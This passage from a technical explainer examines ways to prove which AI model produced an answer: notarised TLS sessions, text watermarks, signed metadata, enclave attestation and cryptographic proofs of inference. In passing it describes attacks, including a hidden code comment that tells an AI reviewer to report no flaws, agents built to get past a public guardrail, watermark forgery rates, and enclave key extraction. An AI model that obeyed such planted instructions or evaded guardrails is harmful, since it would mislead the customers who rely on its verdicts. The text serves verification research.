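3. The firm hands the encrypted answer to the notary. This works as a commitment: the firm can't have substituted an answer of its own, because it could not have computed the tag.
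4. The notary now releases its share, and the firm can check the tag.
5. The firm shows the notary as much of the answer as it wants to, with a proof that the visible part belongs to the encrypted answer.

The notary can then sign a statement for the firm's customers. Zhang and colleagues timed the procedure over a long-distance connection with TLS 1.2, an older version that is still in use. Opening the connection took 2.85 seconds, the joint work on the query took 2.52 seconds, and the proofs for their example applications took between 3 and 13 seconds.

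The firm would at least want to hide its API key, which works like a password. DECO also lets the notary fix the wording of the request in advance and leave blanks for the secrets. In principle, the firm could prove that it sent "Review this code for critical flaws", followed by its code, without disclosing the code.

A firm that hides part of a response can quote the model out of context. If the model wrote "I cannot conclude: no critical flaw found", the firm might reveal only the last four words. Zhang and colleagues guard against one form of this by requiring proof that the visible passage comes from the expected place in the website's response, such as a named field. For an AI answer, customers should insist on seeing the entire field, because half a sentence from the right field can still mislead.

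If the firm and the notary collude, they can add their shares together and forge any answer. The notary could also simply sign a false statement. A firm that wants to be believed should therefore not choose a notary it pays or controls. A customer could act as the notary and so avoid having to trust one, but the customer's software would have to take part while the model was answering, and the result would not convince anyone else.

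Zhang and colleagues suggest consulting several notaries and accepting what most of them report. This works for a share price, which is the same in every session. A language model may answer differently each time, so three honest notaries who each witnessed a separate session could report three different answers.

TLSNotary is an older system of the same kind as DECO. Zhang and colleagues criticised TLSNotary, as it was in 2019, because it worked only with outdated versions of TLS and let the notary see the user's data.

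A notarised session is attractive mainly because the provider cannot veto it. A notary could have witnessed Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA without Google's help. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that exporting data without a website's approval, or even its knowledge, raises legal questions.

A notarised API session can also show more than a shared link, because the request contains the firm's system prompt. Like a signed transcript, it can't show what the provider added to that prompt or confirm which model ran. It also provides no evidence about sessions in which the notary took no part.

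### How a text watermark works

A reader with only the text of the review, and no link or notary, may still be able to have it tested for a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method belongs to a family that began with a proposal Scott Aaronson made in 2022.

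These methods change where the randomness comes from when the software draws the next token. The software takes a secret key and the last few tokens and computes a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The numbers look random, but anyone with the key can compute them again later. Aaronson's method is the easiest to work through by hand. If a candidate has probability *p* and the key gives it the number *r*, the software picks the candidate with the highest value of *r* to the power 1/*p*. Suppose the model has written "The motor module looks":

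| Candidate | Probability *p* | Number from the key *r* | *r* to the power 1/*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| safe | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The model writes "safe". Different preceding words would give different numbers, and over many such choices the model would still choose "sound" six times in ten, so a reader notices nothing.

The detector needs the key but not the prompt. It recomputes *r* for every token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − *r*). Here "safe" contributes 1.61. In text written without the key, high and low numbers are equally common, so each token contributes 1 on average. In watermarked text, tokens with high numbers are chosen more often, so the average might be 1.3. A watermarked text of 200 tokens would then score 260, compared with an average of 200 for unmarked text, and unmarked text scores that high about once in 20,000 cases. With 40 tokens, the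 same average gives 52 instead of 40, and unmarked text scores that high nearly 4% of the time.

When only one token is possible, the model must write it regardless of its number, so the token contributes 1 on average and gives the detector no evidence. Anthropic therefore expects a weaker watermark in factual passages and in code. Text that Claude has only proofread may contain too few of Claude's own token choices for the watermark to be detected.

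Other methods change the odds. One, the Maryland watermark, uses the key to mark some words at each position as "green" and gives them a bonus. If two words are equally likely and only one is green, a bonus of 2 on the model's internal scale raises its probability from 50% to 88%. The detector counts green words. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) report in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that the systems in use preserve the odds on average.

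### What EU law requires for text

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced text watermarks to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form. In Search Engine Journal's summary, the marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically possible. Providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. AI that only assists with standard editing is exempt, though CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, points out that providers may mark such text anyway. Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there's a catch* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

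Article 50 also applies to organisations that use AI. They must tell readers when they publish AI text on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*.

On 10 June 2026 the European Commission published a code of practice with more detailed measures. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes the code as voluntary, with one section for providers and another for organisations that use their tools. Anthropic, which signed the code, counts around 190 signatories. The code doesn't require a watermark on free-form text shorter than 200 tokens. The sentence the firm would most like to quote, "No critical flaw found", is far below that limit and too short for any watermark to be detected.

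These rules mainly target people who might pass off AI text as human. The firm says openly that a model wrote its review, so a removed watermark is a minor problem for its customers. The danger to them is a watermark on a review that the model did not write, or did not write honestly. The law's aims cover forgery to some extent. In a study of text marking published in May, the European Commission (2026) treated how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of the mark's reliability.

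### Watermarks in use

Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. The mark also appears when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic has extended it to some models from before August 2026, but text from six of them may lack a reliable mark if the user changes the temperature or either of two related settings.

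OpenAI followed on 5 October with its own system, textGrain. By default it marks only eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding assistant Codex in the EU, but API customers anywhere can turn it on for some models.

In *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Desmarais reports OpenAI's watermark test results. The company set its detector to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages. On answers to psychology questions, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17%. Nobody outside OpenAI has verified these results, and Cybernews reports much lower detection rates for mathematics and recipes.

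If the figures hold, the detector is 95 times as likely to flag an unedited 400-token passage that carries the watermark as one that doesn't, and about 20 times as likely to find nothing in a passage without the watermark as in one with it. If the firm published a long review supposedly written by ChatGPT with watermarking on, and the detector found nothing, customers would have reason to question that claim, though heavy editing could be an innocent explanation.

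Ordinary customers can't run the test, however. Anthropic offers its text detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to selected businesses that must check their own output. It plans to widen access. OpenAI gives only approved researchers and expert organisations access to its detector, partly because the detector's reliability is limited.

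Even someone with access to the detector has to trust the provider. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* notes that only the holder of the secret key can run the test, so nobody can confirm the result independently. A positive result therefore requires the same trust as a signed statement from the provider, but conveys less. *DHMark* (2026) describes one possible remedy, a research system called PVMark, which proves that the detector ran correctly without revealing the key.

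### Removing and forging a watermark

A provider that published its detector would let everyone check, but would also help forgers. Milis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how much. They tested two watermarking methods, each with one key and with two, and set the detector to flag one unmarked text in a thousand. An attack succeeded if it made the detector give the wrong answer. The ranges below cover all four watermarks:

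| Attack | No access to the detector | Yes-or-no answers | A score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove by rephrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | over 99% |
| Remove by changing a tenth of the words | 2–34% | 2–40% | 16–99% |
| Forge by rephrasing | under 1% | about 1% or less | 6–79% |
| Forge by changing a tenth of the words | under 1% | under 1% | 1–56% |

Rephrasing removes most watermarks even when the attacker has never seen the detector, so keeping the detector secret gives limited protection against removal. Secrecy protects much better against forgery, since attempts to put the mark on someone else's text almost always failed until the attacker could see each token's score.

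Even if a detector only answers yes or no, a forger can fool it with enough attempts, because some unmarked texts pass by chance. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the firm could write differently worded reviews and submit them until one passed, which would take about a hundred attempts on average. A provider could make this harder by setting a stricter threshold or limiting the number of checks.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the provider marks its text with two keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. A forger who works with the public key raises only the public half of the score, and the provider can detect the imbalance. In their tests, the strongest forgery put a convincing mark on almost every text, but the two-key check caught most of the forgeries. Only the provider can run this check, so a customer with doubts still has to ask the provider.

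The firm can avoid this difficulty by starting from text that already has the mark. If Claude writes 400 tokens about the code and reports one critical flaw, the firm can change "One" to "No". In a typical design, each token's number depends on the three tokens before it, so the edit affects about four of the 400 scores. The same edit would invalidate a provider's signature. The firm can also ask Claude for a favourable review of code that Claude has never seen, and the review will carry the mark like any other text Claude writes.

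A watermark can suggest where a text came from but not how it was produced. The detector tests whether enough of the words fit the key. It doesn't reveal the prompt or the number of runs, and it can't tell which words someone changed later. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its watermark doesn't identify a person, account, conversation or prompt. Anthropic says that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

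*DHMark* proposes watermarks that anyone can check but only an authorised issuer can create. Even with this stronger design, a positive result means only that the text contains evidence from the issuer, and the surrounding text may have changed.

### Signed metadata in files

For images, providers can attach a signature to the file. They mostly use C2PA, the open standard behind Content Credentials, which stores a signed record of origin with the picture. The record can include the tool that made the file and the time it was made, which is far more information than a watermark carries. The signature also covers a hash of the picture, so anyone who checks it can detect later changes.

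This works because people usually share an image as a file, and the file can contain the record. When someone copies a paragraph from a chat window into an email, only the characters are copied. The firm could publish its review as a signed PDF, but if a customer quoted two sentences from it, the quotation would not include the signature.

Images can lose their records too. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. OpenAI therefore also adds a SynthID watermark to the pixels, and this watermark can survive a screenshot. OpenAI's public tool checks images for both the record and the watermark, and audio files for a watermark, but the company offers the public no comparable tool for text.

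The signatures also depend on the security of whoever issues them. According to PYMNTS's *Tech's Big Push to Make AI Content Traceable*, Nikon suspended its C2PA signing service in 2025 after a security flaw forced it to revoke every certificate it had issued. The revocation invalidated the proof held by honest photographers as well as by any forgers.

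## Hardware attestation: proving what software answered

Shared links, notarised sessions and watermarks can tie an answer to a provider, but none shows what software the provider ran to produce it. Some processors can supply evidence of this through a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. A TEE is an isolated part of the chip that runs measured code (code that is hashed as it loads) and can sign a statement of what it runs. In principle, a customer who trusts the chip's maker doesn't also have to trust whoever operates the machine.

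According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), an enclave should prevent other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading its memory. It should also block debugging tools and be able to produce a signed proof that it is running the expected code. AI companies want enclaves mainly to keep data secret, but anyone who wants to use an answer as evidence needs the signed proof.

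### From the chip to the signed answer

Suppose the firm with the control software sends its code to a hosting company that runs a model in an enclave. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The chip hashes the hosting company's program as it loads. The result is the measurement.
2. The program generates a key pair inside the enclave and never lets the private key out.
3. The chip signs a document containing the measurement and the program's public key. It signs with a key of its own, which a chain of certificates traces back to the chip's maker.
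4. The model answers. The program hashes the request and the answer, and signs both hashes with the private key from step 2.

The firm's customers verify the maker's certificates and the chip's signature, and compare the measurement with the one they expect. They then use the public key in the document to check the signed answer, as they would any signed transcript.

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) defines a format for such receipts. It is another Internet-Draft, written for the company Cyntrisec, and not a standard. The draft forbids the program from using its signing key for anything but receipts, so nobody can mistake another signed message for one. It also requires customers who want proof of the enclave to reject a chip in debug mode.

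The program can also have the chip sign every answer instead of using a key of its own. If *m* is the measurement, *x* the request, *r* the answer and H the hash function, the chip signs *m* together with H(*x*, *r*). *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used this method, and each signature took about a tenth of a second. That delay hardly matters in a chat, but it adds up in a system that handles many records. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore has the chip certify a key once and uses that key afterwards.

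The lower-overhead method gives weaker evidence about time. As Tsyrulnikov points out, the chip's document usually dates from when the program started, perhaps weeks before the answer. The receipt shows that a key belonging to the measured program signed the answer, but not that the model ran when the chip took the measurement.

### What the measurement has to match

A measurement is useful only if the customer knows what value to expect. The firm could write a program that replies "No critical flaw found" to everything and run it in a genuine enclave. The chip would measure the program correctly, and every signature would be valid. Customers would have strong evidence that a particular program produced the verdict, but they wouldn't know what that program does.

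They need an expected measurement from a source that the firm doesn't control. Ideally the program's source code is public, and someone they trust reads it, builds the program and computes the measurement. The build has to produce the same bytes each time, or the measurements won't match even if the source code is the same.

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, likewise holds in *Attestation in the age of AI* that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. A public log of software versions also helps because it prevents an operator from running a malicious version and hiding it afterwards, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code.

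Phala, a company that sells access to models in enclaves, gives its customers the same advice. According to its documentation, a successful check establishes that the software is a reviewed release only if the customer enforces an independently obtained list of approved configurations. The program's own description of where its source came from can't replace that list.

Customers also have to compare the right measurements. Intel's TDX, one of the main enclave technologies, records several, and the ones that identify the application can be in fields that Tsyrulnikov's format makes optional. The program that writes the receipt determines which of these fields are filled in, so a receipt could match an approved platform without identifying the application that ran on it. Tsyrulnikov requires customers who want proof of a specific program to reject such a receipt.

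Even a complete match does not prove that the model produced the answer from the request. The receipt's two hashes only identify the request and the answer. If the approved program lets its operator type in an answer, a typed answer will get the same valid receipt as a computed one, and only someone who reads the code will notice that the program allows this.

### Where the model's weights come in

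A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, today's largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. A program may load the weights after the chip has measured the program, in which case the measurement is the same whichever model the program loads.

The program can close this gap by hashing the weights and including the hash in what it signs. *Trusted Model Environment* does this once, at start-up, and relies on the result for all later answers. The customer still has to trust the program, because a faulty or malicious one could hash one set of weights and run another. Tsyrulnikov warns that the model hash in a receipt does not by itself prove that anyone loaded those weights.

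Customers also need a reference hash to compare with the hash of the weights. Anyone can compute one for an open model by downloading it, but only the provider can supply one for Claude or GPT, because only the provider has the weights. The provider's hash would still be worth publishing. If someone had measured how often the model misses critical flaws, customers could use the hash to check that the same weights had produced the firm's verdict.

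Most of a large model's computation runs on an accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), which is separate from the main processor. Some accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, have their own enclave features, while others have to be attached to an enclave on the main processor. Tsyrulnikov's receipts cover only the main processor, and the draft forbids presenting them as evidence about the accelerator. Phala says that even a genuine GPU attestation does not by itself tie the GPU to the main-processor enclave that serves the model. It also says the origin of the model weights behind its service is "not generally proven".

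Sometimes the measured program contains no model. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), a gateway in an Amazon enclave passed 30 requests to an outside service and returned a signed record with each answer. The records named the model as gpt-5.5. Verifying the gateway's attestation took less than five milliseconds in 95% of cases.

A gateway like this can do the notary's job in a notarised web session. If the measured program itself makes the encrypted connection to the provider, the firm never holds the keys that would let it forge the reply. The customers can then be confident that the answer came from the provider, but they must still trust the provider about which model ran.

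### Systems in use and on paper

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for tasks that need a larger model than a phone can run. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how it combines enclaves on AMD processors with a hardened platform for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The servers check one another's attestations before they exchange user data. They compare the measurements with "internal reference values", which Google sets.

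Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) summarise the 100 person-days of work in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They explain that the phone trusts a public key built into its software. A Google key store holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that another Google system, Borg Prime, has approved. They concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still expose users' data. They considered this unavoidable because Google designs and builds the chips.

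Outsiders can check only part of this. Google publishes hashes of the server software in a ledger. Anyone can read the audit summary, but the audit did not cover the AMD enclave platform. At launch, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence but had not yet done so.

Apple gives outsiders more to inspect. Its Private Cloud Compute has handled the harder requests from Apple devices since 2024. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that the service will extend to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple says it will publish all the software for inspection and give researchers access to live machines in a research mode. Google Cloud says the host machines' software is open source. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

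An Apple device accepts only server software that Apple has approved, so every user benefits from the check automatically. But neither Apple's announcement nor Google's technical brief mentions a receipt that the user could show to anyone else. Both systems are meant to reassure the user, who doesn't need a receipt for that.

Anthropic has published a design but no product. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) accompanied a paper written with Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. In the design, only two parts of the system decrypt a user's request. One server decrypts it, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again. A small, trusted program called a loader later decrypts it and passes it to the accelerator. A key server releases the decryption keys only after checking the loader's attestation. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's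 build system, which signs a program only after several engineers have reviewed its code. Anthropic would rely on its computing suppliers for physical security, and said it was too early to predict what features might follow. It was also exploring key servers run by independent parties, which would give outsiders a role in checking attestations.

So far, outsiders have no attestation to check. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented confidential inference. Google and Amazon rent out enclaves, but their services for Gemini and other models did not offer inference inside them. The survey estimates that providers could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

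Smaller services already return receipts signed in an enclave. A sample receipt from Phala names the open model GLM-5.3 and records, in order, that the gateway received a request, chose a route, verified the machine behind it, and returned an answer. It also includes hashes of the request and the answer. Customers who have the exact request and answer can check the hashes, the signature and the gateway's attestation.

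The entry about the machine behind the gateway is only the gateway's own claim. A customer who wants independent evidence has to fetch and examine a separate record, and how much that record covers depends on which company hosts the model. Only the account that made the request can access the receipt, so the firm would have to download it and pass it on.

OpenGradient, another such service, has a web page for this check. According to its *Verify Attestation*, anyone can paste in a response's details and test the enclave's signature in the browser, using a key from a public blockchain registry. An outsider can therefore check more about an answer from one of these little-known services than about one from ChatGPT or Claude.

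### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues, at Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, applied attestation to AI agents, programs that let a model use tools and act for someone. An agent's developer may claim to run a guardrail, a filter meant to block unsafe requests and answers. Users can't tell whether this is true, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's instructions to let them check.

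The Proof-of-Guardrail system puts the guardrail in a public program that also controls everything going into and out of the agent. The chip measures this program before the program loads the developer's private agent. In symbols, the answer is *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*), where *f* is the public program, *x* the user's request and *s* the secret agent. The chip signs the measurement of *f* together with the hash of *x* and *r*. Users can confirm, without seeing *s*, that the guardrail ran.

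Jin and colleagues tested the system on Amazon's enclaves, with an outside service supplying the model, GPT-5.1. They altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the answer in another 100, and the check caught every change. These tests show that the implementation works, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker.

Running inside the enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower on average, though response times varied widely. Checking an attestation took about five milliseconds. Hosting cost 18.5 times as much, nineteen cents an hour instead of one cent, because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory, which requires a bigger machine.

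Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the result as proof of safety. In their test, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe content. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. If the public program has a security flaw, the agent might switch off the guardrail from inside the enclave. The chip never measures the agent, so the attestation would look the same. One precaution is to let developers load only text, such as instructions for the model, and no code that the enclave could execute.

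The same design would suit the control software. A public program could contain the request "Review this code for critical flaws", take the firm's code as its secret input, send both to a model and sign the verdict together with a hash of the code. An auditor could later compare the hash with the software the firm delivered. The customers would know exactly what the firm had asked without seeing the code, whereas with a signed transcript they can check the instructions only if they or an auditor can read the whole request.

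The same warning applies here. The firm could hide a comment in its code telling any AI reviewer to report no flaws, and the public program would pass the comment to the reviewer. The firm could also rerun the program until it got the verdict it wanted. Tsyrulnikov's receipts contain a sequence number, but it resets whenever the program restarts, so it can't serve as a run counter.

### The attacks of 2025

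Hardware attestation depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that broke enclave protections on machines the attacker could physically access.

The Battering RAM and WireTap attacks together defeated enclave technologies from Intel and AMD, according to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that they affected one older generation of Intel server processors. The TEE.fail attack, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, extended the threat to newer processors. CyberInsider puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could extract the keys that sign attestations and use them to undermine NVIDIA's GPU protections.

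Someone who has such a key can run any software on any computer, without an enclave, and sign a document with whatever measurement the customer expects. The certificates are genuine, so every check passes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that before 2025 one could argue that a valid attestation also implied intact hardware, but that this argument no longer holds.

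Neither chip maker promised a fix. Intel said it still considers such physical attacks out of scope despite the new research. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Their position is consistent, but it limits the value of their certificates, which can show that the maker produced a chip but not what its owner has done to it since.

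Flashbots, whose enclave-based system BuilderNet featured in the TEE.fail research, replied that the researchers had attacked a test copy in a laboratory. Its production system restricts who can be an operator to avoid physical attacks. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on controlling who handles the machines, which the chip's signature doesn't prove.

### When the claimant owns the machine

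A firm that runs the enclave on its own server can tamper with it without breaking into a building or being noticed by anyone outside the firm. To extract the key, it needs equipment costing less than $1,000, a skilled employee and some time. Once it has the key, it can forge more attestations at almost no cost. This is a small expense for a supplier with a large contract at stake, so customers should give such an attestation little more weight than the supplier's own signature.

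Extracting the key is harder if the firm rents the machine from an independent host. The firm would need an accomplice with access to the data centre, and the host would be risking its reputation over one client's software review. But customers have to know that the machine really is there. An attestation that leads back to Intel shows that a genuine Intel chip signed it, not where the chip is, so the firm could buy the same model of server and claim to be renting it.

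The certificates for Amazon's enclaves trace back to Amazon Web Services, which also runs the machines. A valid document therefore identifies the host as well as the software, but customers have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly. Jin and colleagues openly accept this because the developer already relies on Amazon for hosting.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* proposes a more general remedy, which is to include in the attestation, or supply with it, a verifiable statement of who controls the hardware and whether it is protected against tampering. Apple's extension to Google's data centres already includes something similar. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, it also requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor's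 chip should not be enough to meet the requirement.

Tamper detection could also help a firm that wants to keep its own server, since a sealed case that erased the keys when opened would make them harder to extract. An outside inspector would have to seal the case before the firm ever had the server to itself, because the firm could otherwise extract the keys first. The inspector would also have to confirm later that the case was still intact.

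None of these measures helps much when the claimant also makes the chip. If Google cited an answer from Gemini as evidence in its own favour, an attestation from Google's TPUs would still rest on Google's word, however well the hardware worked. To rule out a false claim, someone else would have to run the model on another maker's chips, or Google would have to supply a proof of inference, which requires no trust in any chip.

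## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an answer

The party that computes a proof of inference, called the prover, may use any hardware and software, because a false proof fails the check no matter who made it. Owning the machine therefore doesn't help a firm forge a proof, whereas it can let the firm steal an enclave's signing key.

Before taking requests, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each answer, it computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from that request. The customer then runs a program on an ordinary computer that checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the answer, and either accepts or rejects it. The customer never sees the weights.

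Cryptographers want such a system to have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover's proofs pass. Soundness means that a dishonest prover has a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. A company that keeps its weights secret needs zero knowledge. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), an unreviewed preprint from the company MoonMath.ai, describes a system that lacks it and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Solberg therefore intends the system for open models.

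### Committing to the weights

A hash tree lets the provider commit to all the weights and later reveal some of them without revealing the rest. With a single hash of all the weights, the provider could not prove anything about one weight without revealing the others. To build the tree, the software hashes small blocks of weights, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until only one hash remains, called the root. Publishing the root commits the provider to every weight. To reveal one block, the provider supplies it along with the neighbouring hash at each level, and anyone can recompute the root and check that it matches the published one. A tree over a billion blocks has 30 levels, so the provider needs to supply only 30 hashes with the block.

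The main systems also encode the data with an error-correcting code before hashing it. Two different sets of weights then differ in a large share of the encoded positions, so opening a few positions at random exposes a prover who uses the wrong weights. The provider of a closed model also mixes in secret random values so that the opened positions reveal nothing.

### How to check a multiplication without repeating it

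Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 69 billion multiplications by the usual method. Checking the result takes only about 50 million, with a trick that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s. Suppose the prover claims that A times B equals C:

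```
A = | 1  2 |    B = | 5  6 |    C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |        | 43  50 |
```

The checker picks two numbers at random, say 3 and 5, and uses them to shrink each matrix to a single column:

1. B gives 5×3 + 6×5 = 45 and 7×3 + 8×5 = 61.
2. Applying A to that column gives 1×45 + 2×61 = 167 and 3×45 + 4×61 = 379.
3. C gives 19×3 + 22×5 = 167 and 43×3 + 50×5 = 379.

The last two columns agree. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, step 3 would give 384 and the check would fail. The error would go undetected only if the second random number were 0. Proof systems draw these numbers from a very large range. With two billion possible values, a wrong product has at most a one in two billion chance of passing, provided the prover had to fix C before learning the random numbers.

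A customer can't run even this check on a closed model, because step 1 uses the weights in B. A procedure called sumcheck, on which Solberg's system relies, leaves that work to the prover. Take the entry 43 in C, which is 3×5 + 4×7. The prover replaces the pair 3 and 4 with the formula 3 + *t*, which equals 3 when *t* is 0 and 4 when *t* is 1. In the same way it replaces 5 and 7 with 5 + 2*t*. It then multiplies the two formulas and sends the result:

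g(*t*) = (3 + *t*)(5 + 2*t*) = 15 + 11*t* + 2*t*²

The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 15 + 28 = 43 and picks a random *t*, say 10. The prover now has to justify only one product, g(10) = 13 × 25 = 325. A prover who had claimed 44 would have had to send a different formula, which could agree with the true one for at most two values of *t*. The false formula would almost certainly give a value at 10 that differs from the product of the true factors, 13 and 25.

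Each round halves the list of products, so a sum of 4,096 products is reduced to one after 12 rounds. The two factors of that product are random blends of the original entries. The provider proves that the blend of weights matches the weights it committed to, and the blend from the other matrix becomes the next claim to check. Solberg's system works backwards this way through the model's layers, from the answer to the prompt. For steps that are not multiplications, such as turning scores into probabilities, the provider uses fixed tables and proves that every pair of input and output appears in them.

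The prover gets each random number by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so no customer has to be online to supply the numbers. Anyone can recompute them later.

A proof takes little compute to check but a lot to produce, because the prover must commit to the intermediate values of the whole computation. Solberg counts about 600 billion of these values when Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, processes one text of 16,384 tokens.

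### Why provers use whole numbers

Models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU may add in a different order when it handles a different number of requests at once, and the tiny difference that results can change which token is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

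A proof needs an exact definition of the right result, so Solberg and Anthropic both rewrite the model to use only whole numbers, which makes it a slightly different model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard collection of texts. The practical difference may be smaller than that, since the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

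The difference still matters for the control software. If someone has run trials to measure how often the ordinary model misses critical flaws, customers can't assume that the whole-number version misses them equally often. Someone would have to repeat the trials on that version.

### FlashProve

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference. Anthropic released the prototype, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

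The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. The team took a third party's compressed version, with four bits per weight, and rewrote the computation in whole numbers.

A single NVIDIA H100 GPU can produce the proofs because the software loads the weights one layer at a time. The host computer needs about 290 GB of memory. The software processes 24 texts together at a combined 110 tokens per second, so a batch of 1,024-token texts takes almost four minutes, or about nine seconds of GPU time per text. Each proof is about 19 MB. Checking it doesn't require a GPU and takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

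The provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights before the first proof, and has to repeat this after roughly 16 million requests. Customers download a 6.5 MB commitment once.

Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's comparison, proving took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a popular program for running models, took to process the same texts as prompts. A model can process the tokens of a prompt together but has to write its answer one token at a time, so prompts usually take less GPU time per token. The ratio therefore doesn't measure how much GPU time proofs would add to an ordinary conversation.

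A provider would need an enormous number of extra GPUs to prove every answer, but proving an occasional answer that someone wants to cite costs very little. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, nine seconds of proving costs less than a cent.

Older systems were much slower. One of them, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's technical report. FlashProve would need about nine seconds. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model, but has not published its code, according to Infobae.

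Solberg's system makes different compromises:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | about 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Checking time on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
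| Hides the weights | yes | no |
| Covers random choice of tokens | no | yes |

The two proving ratios are not comparable because they use different baselines. Solberg's is the time needed to run the whole-number model. Each developer measured its own system.

### Which part of a reply the proof covers

*Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* (Ticong) points out that each proof in FlashProve's main benchmark checked one generated token per request. Such a proof shows that the committed model ranks that token highest given the preceding text, but not where the preceding text came from. Someone at the firm could type "No critical flaw" as the start of the model's reply and obtain a valid proof that the next word is "found".

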